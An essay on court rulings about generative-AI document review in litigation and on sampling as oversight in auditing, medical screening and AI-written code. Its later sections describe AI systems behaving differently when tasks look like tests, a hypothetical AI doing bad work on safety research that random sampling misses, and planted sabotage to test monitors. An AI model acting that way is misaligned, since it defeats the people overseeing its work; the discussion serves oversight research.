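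According to HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI*, the plaintiffs asked whether LinkedIn would use a training set, what the error, recall and precision rates were, how it would resolve conflicts between the AI and its lawyers, and whether the AI would only rank documents or make the final decision. LinkedIn answered that there was no training set, that aiR would make the final responsiveness calls, and that people would review samples from each category of verdict. It relied on the protocol in refusing to answer the other questions.

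The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California to prohibit the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees whose documents it was searching, and to make the company disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the verdicts. Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on June 30 and the court entered on July 1.

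On the search strings, Beeler followed *Biomet* and *Livingston*, which had allowed parties to filter documents with keywords before applying review software. The plaintiffs had never argued that these 25 strings were too narrow. If they had, she wrote, their concern "might be warranted", and she told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. Running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of files from all 19 employees, since the files of just two came to about 800 gigabytes. In a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied*, she pointed to "significant costs related to processing, hosting, and human review."

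A larger collection still costs money to process and host, but the cost of human review is a weaker reason to limit it when a machine makes the final call. LinkedIn's staff were going to read only samples for responsiveness, so collecting more documents would mainly add the work of checking the responsive ones for privilege. ComplexDiscovery notes that people in the business had been asking whether cheaper AI review should entitle opponents to a wider search. Beeler didn't rule that out for other cases, but the plaintiffs gave her no figures to weigh.

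She refused the error figures for two reasons. First, the protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and she called aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Second, the request was discovery on discovery, which requires evidence of a specific deficiency, but the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

The plaintiffs never contested the use of aiR to make the final call. Peck (2026), a retired judge, and Reema Holz, his colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, acknowledge this in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, but still call the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. "Accept" overstates what the judge did, since nobody asked her to decide the issue. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) describe the order more accurately in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*,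 noting that Beeler neither said she was approving the use of AI nor subjected it to extra scrutiny.

Software had been excluding unread documents since *Da Silva Moore*, but it was trained on documents that lawyers had coded. In LinkedIn's review, the language model instead worked only from a prompt, which the plaintiffs had not seen. The lawyer who signs the response must therefore rely on the prompt and the samples as evidence of a reasonable inquiry. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, lawyers who use generative AI should carry out "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review".

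### What the parties agreed in *James v. Cerebras*

On July 7, a week after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the same district entered a protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that gives the requesting party much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs failed to get. The parties had agreed on the terms, so Illman did not have to resolve a dispute as he had in his *Tremblay* order on recall.

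eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* sets out the main ones. A party using AI must identify the model, its version and where it runs. It must explain how it selected the documents for the AI, which types of file it left out and how it will review those. It must disclose every prompt, and if it changes one later, it has three business days to show the other side the edits.

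To check for relevant documents that the AI missed, the party reads a sample of about 2,400 of the documents it rejected, enough for 95 percent confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. eDiscovery Today describes an "expectation" that elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, will not exceed 3 percent. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes firmer wording, that the rate "shall not exceed 3%".

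The human review in the Redgrave study would have passed this test even though it missed more than a third of the responsive documents. Its elusion rate was 2.95 percent (26 out of 880).

Another term, covering keyword filtering, may protect the requesting party better. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that a party planning to filter documents by keyword before the AI reviews them must say so, compare the number of hits with and without the keywords, and let its opponent sample what the keywords excluded. Such a sample could have given the LinkedIn plaintiffs the evidence Beeler found they lacked against the search strings.

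*Schulte* came before *Cerebras*, and the two orders do not conflict. In *Schulte*, Beeler decided what a court will force on a party that objects, while in *Cerebras*, Illman signed a protocol that both parties had accepted. Minerva26, a legal research company, also mistakenly places *Schulte* a week after *Cerebras*, and it sees "opposite instincts" in the two judges, who sit in the same district. Kelly Twigger, who hosts Minerva26's podcast, thought *Cerebras* was the first agreed protocol to treat generative AI as a category of its own, but said she would never have agreed to it herself.

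### Whether the other side may see the prompt

eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties had not claimed their prompts as work product. No court in the rulings discussed here has decided whether a party must reveal the prompt it uses to review its own documents.

Quinn Emanuel sets out three possible comparisons for prompts: search terms, which parties routinely exchange and negotiate; seed sets, which some judges have refused to make a party reveal; and written protocols for human reviewers, which lawyers rarely share and courts widely treat as work product. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to label their prompts as work product and to be careful about describing them in court.

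A prompt most closely resembles a review protocol, since lawyers often copy one from the other. It may describe the client's view of the case and name the people its lawyers are worried about. But an opponent has more reason to see a prompt than a protocol. Twenty-four reviewers will interpret a narrow instruction differently, and some will mark documents relevant that a strict reading would exclude. A model is likely to apply the instruction more uniformly. The opponent also can't sample coded training documents, as the FTC did in *Uber*, because there are none, so the prompt is the only record of what the party told the software to look for.

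A judge could order a party to disclose the part of its prompt that defines what is responsive, and let it withhold the part that describes the case and its people. The definition reveals little more than the search terms and objections that parties already exchange. But even the complete prompt would not let the opponent predict the results, because the opponent doesn't have the documents or, unless the protocol requires it, the name and version of the model. A sample of the documents the model rejected would be better evidence of what the prompt did.

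Courts have begun to rule on prompts in other settings. Minerva26 lists three cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, judges protected prompts that litigants had written for themselves. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an expert witness's prompts had to be disclosed. Twigger argued in June 2026 that calling prompts "search terms" would not shield them.

Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (December 2, 2026) reports the most recent ruling, which also concerns an expert. A district judge decided that the prompts used to choose which documents the expert would read were part of the basis for her opinions, so they fall under Rule 26's disclosure requirements. Nobody had kept a complete record of them. The ruling doesn't automatically extend to lawyers reviewing their client's files, because it rests on a testifying expert's duty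 to explain the basis for her opinions. But it gives every party a reason to save its prompts. Quinn Emanuel recommends a memorandum with each version of the prompt, the settings and the test results.

### *Gormsen v. Meta*

Six months before *Schulte*, an English tribunal considered AI review in a much larger case. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million Facebook users, alleging that Meta abused its dominance by making them give up data about their activity elsewhere. The claim is provisionally valued at around £3 billion.

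Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* quotes the tribunal's ruling of December 16, 2025, which called technology "a curse and a cure" because it had multiplied the documents to be searched but might also make searching them faster and cheaper. ComplexDiscovery, relying on the same law firm, reports that the tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI review. The tribunal did not regard the technology as experimental, or as generally inappropriate where it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but it doubted that tools based on large language models could cope with a case this complex. LinkedIn's plan went further than assisting reviewers, because the model would replace the first human reading.

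The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025) repeats a principle from an earlier case that it is for the disclosing party "to specify what search it has carried out" and to say why any further search would be unreasonable. The tribunal may also rule in advance on what a reasonable search requires. In *Schulte*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to find a fault before they could learn more than the protocol entitled them to. The English rule does not mention error rates, but an opponent could naturally ask for them when the disclosing party explains its search.

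### Old rules or new ones

Peck and Holz regard *Schulte* as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. They treat generative AI as a newer kind of TAR and say judges should ask whether the process was reasonable and proportionate. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, go further, warning that a special framework would cause needless disruption. The three work for the law firm WilmerHale, and their advice is mainly for parties producing documents.

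A good argument for this view is that a random sample of rejected documents measures what a review missed, whether the review used keywords, a classifier or a prompt. Stricter rules for AI alone could also drive parties back to methods whose results nobody measures, which was Peck's worry in *Rio Tinto*.

But the older cases contain more than one rule that courts could extend. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck approved the method partly because the plaintiffs would see the training documents and the final sample, and LinkedIn's opponents will see neither. Generative AI review has no training documents, so applying the old rules to it removes a safeguard unless the prompt or a sample takes its place. Quinn Emanuel also quotes a 2025 New Jersey decision, *In re Insulin Pricing*, according to which courts have required "some level of transparency and validation" for TAR.

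Davies and colleagues reply that a well-designed workflow has quality control throughout, and that a judge who refuses to order disclosure of error figures is showing confidence in the workflow as a whole. But the human review in the Redgrave study passed its own check with a perfect score, which is evidence against trusting a workflow without an independent measurement.

Cameron accepts that the existing tests work for yes-or-no decisions, provided they cover people and software together. He wants new benchmarks for everything else the same products do. Lawyers already use them to write summaries, chronologies and descriptions of privileged documents, and there is no answer key for scoring a chronology. He also wants a proper test of persuasion, in which researchers would show an expert the AI's reasoning on documents the expert had accepted and on ones the expert had rejected. A second,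 independent expert would then decide which changes of mind were corrections.

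## What the precedent suggests for other institutions

### What courts gave up

Before predictive coding, law firms had long used keyword searches to exclude documents that nobody opened, but a person normally looked at each remaining document before setting it aside. No rule required this, since the law required only a reasonable inquiry, but it meant that a judge could in principle ask the reader why a document had been set aside. Since 2012, courts have let parties use predictive coding to set aside documents that no person has opened. Under the better protocols, the other side gets an estimate of how many of those documents were responsive.

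Lawyers also learned things from reading that recall doesn't measure. Endo quotes a partner at a large law firm who asked, "how will we substitute that function of learning from the documents". Lawyers still learn from the documents the software ranks highly, but these resemble the examples the lawyers have already coded and so are less likely to show that the dispute is about something else.

This loss is easy to exaggerate, because the readers often knew little about the case. Remus and Levy (2017) found in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* that lawyers at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers billed only 4.1 percent of their hours to document review between 2012 and early 2015. The figure leaves out contract lawyers, who had already taken over much of the work. One of them sued for overtime pay, alleging that his whole job was to look for search terms, sort documents into categories set by others,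 and sometimes black out passages. In 2015, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit agreed that work a machine could have done was not the practice of law.

Remus and Levy object that the court never asked whether a machine works differently from a person and so makes different mistakes. The criticism is fair, but if the contract lawyer described his job accurately, his client would have lost very little understanding by replacing him with software.

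### Six conditions

No court has listed general conditions for replacing readers with software. The following six are an inference from the rulings and the studies behind them:

1. Researchers had measured how well human readers did, and the results were poor.
2. A person can judge any single document in minutes, so people can check a sample.
3. The software has already classified the documents when someone draws the sample.
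4. One missed document is usually tolerable.
5. An opponent has a reason to look for gaps.
6. People still read the documents that decide the case.

Discovery itself only partly meets these conditions. The studies of human accuracy tested hired reviewers working quickly, so they support replacing that kind of reading but not an expert's careful reading. Most documents are quick to judge, though some short messages make sense only in context.

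If the sample is drawn after the software has classified every document, the sampled documents cannot have received special treatment. A party loses this protection if it trains the software on the sample or keeps drawing new samples until one gives a good result.

Courts can tolerate a missed document because the law requires only a reasonable search and many documents repeat one another. This does little to help a plaintiff whose case depends on one email. The opposing party has money at stake and its own witnesses, but courts often deny it the figures it would need to prove that something is missing.

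The last condition, that the software determines which documents go unread but not who wins, is easy to overlook because it doesn't concern accuracy. Lawyers on both sides read the documents they plan to use, and a judge or jury sees the ones that matter at trial. Someone will probably notice if the software wrongly includes a document, so the main remaining danger is that it wrongly excludes one and nobody ever sees it.

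The table applies the same conditions to three other kinds of work. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Condition | Financial auditing | Screening for medical reviews | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work measured and poor | Not the reason for the change | Measured, and fairly good | Little measured |
| Quick to judge one item | Yes for invoices, no for estimates | Yes for abstracts | Only for small changes |
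| Sample drawn after the decision | Yes | Yes, if the team samples what it excluded | Yes for finished code, no for tests before release |
| One miss tolerable | Yes, below a set amount | Usually | Often not |
| Someone has reason to look for gaps | Investors, with little access | Other researchers, with good access | Often nobody outside the company |
| People read what matters most | Yes | Yes | Less and less |

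### How auditors stopped checking every entry

Financial auditors gave up complete checking more than a century before lawyers did. As companies grew in the nineteenth century, auditors could no longer compare every entry in the books with a receipt or invoice. They began test-checking, which means examining a selection of entries and relying on the company's own controls for the rest.

English judges accepted sampling by auditors under a standard much like the one in Rule 26(g). In *In re London and General Bank* (1895), Lord Justice Lindley held that an auditor must use reasonable care and skill but does not guarantee the accounts. He wrote that where nothing looked suspicious, business people checked "a few cases at haphazard" and assumed that similar ones were correct. The court still held the auditor liable because he had known that the bank's loans were in trouble and had not told the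 shareholders plainly.

Auditors later adopted statistical sampling, and they have an advantage over lawyers because every entry has an amount. Suppose a company's customers owe it £100 million. The auditor can count through the debts from a random starting point and select the debt that contains every millionth pound. Any debt of £1 million or more is certain to be selected, while a debt of £10,000 has a 1 percent chance. An unread email has no comparable measure of importance. A classifier's score measures how much the email resembles others that lawyers have coded, and two emails with the same score may differ greatly in their importance to the case.

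But a sample of entries can test only what the company has recorded. If the company omits a debt it owes, no sample will include it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the equivalent result for document review, where no amount of checking what a party produced can show how much it missed.

Records can also agree with each other and still be false. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork for the company's stock without inspecting the stock itself. The American auditing profession then began to require auditors to attend stock counts and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. A recall figure has the same weakness, because it doesn't count relevant documents in a mailbox that the party never collected.

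Two well-known books differ in emphasis on what this kind of assurance achieves. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of government without good evidence that it worked. In his account, auditors increasingly check an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, and the organization learns to produce the records that auditors want. Outsiders mainly get comfort. When an audit fails, people tend to blame the auditor and ask for more auditing, so failures rarely discredit auditing itself.

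In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders do not trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit calculations more formal as railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies attacked its water projects. Outsiders can hold an official to a numerical rule, although the rule may also exclude knowledge that does not fit it.

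Power's account fits the cases in which a judge approved a procedure without saying what result would be good enough. It also fits a 3 percent ceiling on elusion, which a party can meet without finding any relevant documents. Porter's account better explains why opposing lawyers bargain over confidence levels. They do not trust each other, and the weaker side can demand a recall figure. Neither Power nor Porter was writing about predictive coding, so applying their arguments to it is an inference.

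Auditing meets several of the conditions. A trained person can check an invoice quickly, although the value of a long-term contract or a doubtful loan may take days to assess and still be a matter of opinion. Auditors set an amount below which they tolerate errors, and they examine the largest and most unusual items themselves. But they adopted test-checking because there were too many entries to check them all. No experiment had shown that complete checking was inaccurate.

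Auditing and discovery differ most in who does the checking. An auditor is independent of the company's staff and can demand its records, while in discovery the producing party usually measures its own review. But the company pays the auditor, and the investors who would lose from a bad audit seldom see the underlying records. An opponent in a lawsuit wants to find mistakes and pays its own lawyers to look for them.

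### Screening studies for medical reviews

A systematic review tries to combine all the available studies on a medical question. Researchers search databases, screen thousands of titles and abstracts, then read the full text of those that pass. The work is similar enough to discovery that both fields use the same ranking software and stopping rules. According to Fletcher and Stevenson, researchers originally developed the stopping rules for litigants who had to produce a fixed share of their relevant documents.

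Human screeners do much better than the legal reviewers did. In a randomized trial published in 2020, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that one person screening abstracts missed 13 percent of the relevant studies, and two people working independently missed 3 percent. Software with a recall of 80 percent would satisfy many litigants, but it would miss more studies than a single human screener. The argument that software need only match poor human performance therefore doesn't apply to abstract screening, and a review team has to require higher recall than a court would.

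The other conditions hold fairly well. A trained person can usually judge an abstract in a minute or two, and the team can sample what the software excluded. People then read every study included in the review and interpret the evidence themselves.

How much a missed study matters depends on which one it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that leaving out items at random mainly makes an estimate less precise, while leaving them out in a pattern can make it wrong. Suppose there are 20 equally large trials of a drug and the software misses two. If it misses two at random, the confidence interval becomes about 5 percent wider. If it misses the only two that report a serious side effect, because they describe the effect in unusual words, the review could wrongly call the drug safe.

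Medical reviewers have no opposing party to challenge their work, but outsiders can check it more easily than a litigant can check what the other side produced. The studies are mostly public, and good reviews publish their search terms and list the studies they included. A scientist whose trial is missing from the list will notice, whereas in a lawsuit the person best placed to recognize a missing email usually works for the party that failed to produce it.

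Screening studies for medical reviews is a better candidate for sampling than discovery was, even though it needs a higher standard. The researchers want the right answer, the material is open, and missing one study at random rarely changes the conclusion.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies now face the problem that law firms faced with email. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

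The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

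People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew much faster, roughly ninefold on these figures. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. Such measures are coarse, according to He and colleagues, who warn that the share of changes accepted means less once review has become lenient or automated. The study also covered only one company, which encouraged AI use and did not limit it.

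AI code review has not clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who had adopted it had no less difficulty keeping up. AI review dealt with minor problems, but developers worried about relying on it too much. People disagree about what should replace the old routine. Some developers insist that a person must approve every change, others want people to review only certain kinds of changes, and the company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review code at all.

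Sampling is an obvious compromise. Each quarter, the company could draw 300 accepted pull requests at random and have senior engineers examine each one thoroughly. If the engineers found no serious faults, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of that quarter's accepted pull requests had a serious fault they would have recognized. The company would learn more from this than from the reversal rate. Sampling would also meet the condition about timing, because the AI would have finished the code before anyone chose which pull requests to examine. Testing a model before release does not meet that condition, because the model may behave differently when a task looks like a test.

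### Faults too rare for a sample to find

A 1 percent fault rate may be acceptable for the layout of a web page but not for code that handles payments or controls an AI system's access to other computers. By the rule of three, the number of fault-free checks needed to rule out a given fault rate with 95 percent confidence is about three divided by that rate. The figures in the table are for checks that take five minutes each and never miss a fault.

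| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at five minutes each | Faults in a billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours | 1,000 |

Checking three million outputs would take 125 people a year, and a single faulty output would invalidate the result. Three million is also about 15 times the 196,212 pull requests in the study by He and colleagues. Even if engineers had read all of those pull requests and found no faults, they could have ruled out only fault rates above about one in 65,000 in later work.

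That estimate also assumes that later work will resemble the work already checked. A discovery collection is fixed, so a sample of the documents a party set aside describes that same set. A company that uses AI keeps receiving new outputs, often from a newer model or in response to new kinds of request. Three million checks that found no errors in last year's model would not provide the same assurance about this year's.

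Courts could avoid this problem because they never tried to rule out rare misses. A party that finds 75 percent of the responsive documents has usually done well, even if it has missed thousands. The missed documents also stay on a server, and a judge can order the party to search again. By contrast, if an AI agent deletes a database or sends confidential files to a stranger, the harm may be irreversible by the time an auditor draws a sample.

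Companies can do better than random sampling if they know where the risks are. They can have people read every change to the payment system and sample the rest, much as auditors examine every large debt. They can also plant faults deliberately and count how many their reviewers catch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight system detects the sabotage. This method does not need millions of checks, but it measures only how well the system catches faults that someone thought to plant, not how often unplanned faults occur.

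### Work that is slow to judge, and faults that cluster

The calculation above also assumes that a person can recognize a fault in five minutes. That may be reasonable for a short change to a familiar program. But a new training method for an AI model may involve hundreds of separate changes and experiments, and a mistake may show up only months later, in the trained model's behavior. Bodkin and colleagues accept that even the people responsible often cannot explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry can.

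When experts cannot tell whether a piece of work is sound, a larger random sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often they object to the work, which may be very different from how often it is faulty. Disputes over relevance caused a milder version of this problem in discovery. A senior lawyer could settle those disputes by ruling on what counted as responsive, but no one can settle whether a program is secure that way.

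An overall fault rate can also hide faults that cluster in the most important work. Remus and Levy warned of this in discovery. People often write differently when making a major decision or doing something they may have to answer for. They may become vague or formal, or use a code, such as saying they bought "two pounds of flounder" to report that a deal is done. Software trained on ordinary documents may then miss the most damaging ones without any warning, because it cannot detect the error. The test on Jeb Bush's emails found no such pattern, though officials had little to hide on the topics it covered.

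A made-up example shows how a random sample could miss a similar cluster in AI work. Suppose safety research makes up 2 percent of an AI system's tasks, and the system does bad work on half of its safety tasks and good work on everything else. Its overall fault rate is 1 percent. A random sample of 300 tasks would contain about six safety tasks and about three faults, which a manager could easily dismiss as unrelated mistakes. A separate sample of 50 safety tasks would contain about 25 faults, but someone would have to suspect a problem with the safety research before drawing that sample.

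In a lawsuit, some of that suspicion comes from the opposing party. A company that uses AI on its own code or research has no opposing party, and the employees who check the work may be under pressure to release it. Customers and regulators usually see only the finished product.

Prosecutors may fill a small part of the gap. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on December 3, 2026. It directs federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system and what the system did, and whether it was reasonable for the company to choose an arrangement under which the AI provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs. The memorandum creates no new legal duty, and prosecutors usually get involved after something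 has gone wrong. But companies need to keep records before they can draw a sample from them.

### The case for following the courts

The best argument for following the courts' example is that the alternative was hired readers who worked fast and knew little about the case, not careful reading of everything. Nobody measured what those readers missed. Predictive coding led researchers and some judges to count the misses, and they could then apply a counting method, such as the one in the *Broiler Chicken* order, to human readers too.

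Much the same could be true of code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, before and after AI began writing most of the code. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely, but the record does not show which ones. If the company replaced some of these approvals with thorough reviews of a random sample, its engineers would learn more about the code's quality while reading less of it.

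This argument depends on the company spending some of its savings on checking. Endo notes that scholars have not agreed on who should benefit when predictive coding makes discovery cheaper. A court could let the producing party keep the money or require it to search more widely. A company that stops reviewing its code faces a similar choice, but usually no judge asks how it used the savings.

### Remus's objection

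Dana Remus, a law professor, made the best-known case for caution in "The Uncertain Promise of Predictive Coding" (2014). She accepted that the software could give lawyers the help they needed with enormous collections, but her main fear was that they would unintentionally hand control of discovery to vendors and computer scientists. A lawyer can supervise a contract reviewer because both understand the task, but a lawyer who does not understand the software can sign for its results without being able to supervise it.

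According to Endo, Remus also observed that courts were asking opposing lawyers to cooperate more just as they were giving up on comprehensive searches. She thought the combination might weaken a system that relies on each side to fight for its client. She also asked how poor litigants could challenge a method they could not afford to understand. Yet she did not want judges to hold expert hearings on the software, because she expected vendors to end up testifying about their own products, which would leave lawyers with even less control. Instead, she wanted the legal profession to take a more active part in designing and using the technology.

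Later events partly support her. In *Biomet*, a federal judge approved a process after confusing a low elusion rate with a small loss, and the parties in *Cerebras* repeated the weakness 13 years later by using a 3 percent ceiling on that rate. But some lawyers did learn the subject, although most lawyers and judges have not. Maura Grossman, for example, helped develop the leading method and wrote one of the strictest protocols for testing it.

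Endo's objection seems stronger for AI research than for discovery. She separates accuracy and cost, which statistics can confirm, from participation, which requires explanations people can understand. In discovery, the opposing lawyers still read the documents they receive and can build a case from them, whereas in an AI laboratory the next reader of AI-written code may be another AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore and that his colleagues were "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of such work. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding and debugging code.

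Sampling depends on people who can judge the sampled items, and they learn to do that largely by doing the work that AI takes over. A company could save money for a few years by having experienced engineers check a sample of AI-written code, then find that it has trained nobody to replace them. Law firms may have a similar problem, but future lawyers will still have to read documents to prepare for trial.

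### Sampling people's understanding

Bodkin and colleagues say that approving AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". Taken literally, this would make much of what courts have accepted since 2012 meaningless too, because the lawyer who signs a discovery response has usually not read the documents the software rejected. But the lawyer is certifying a reasonable search for documents that other people will read, while a research team that approves a training method is vouching for something that may go straight into an AI system.

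The proposal keeps the random sample but uses it to test whether a team understands its own research. Auditors would choose pieces of research and question the people responsible for them in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without letting them use AI to produce answers. At least one person on the team would have to understand each important aspect. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until it fixed the problem.

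A manageable number of audits is enough because they are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding rather than a rare fault. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, and 17 would find a failure only about 58 percent of the time.

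No laboratory has tested the proposal. Passing an audit would not prove that the work was free of faults, because people who understand a program well still make mistakes in it. But the audits would help the organization keep people who can recognize a fault when one appears in a sample.
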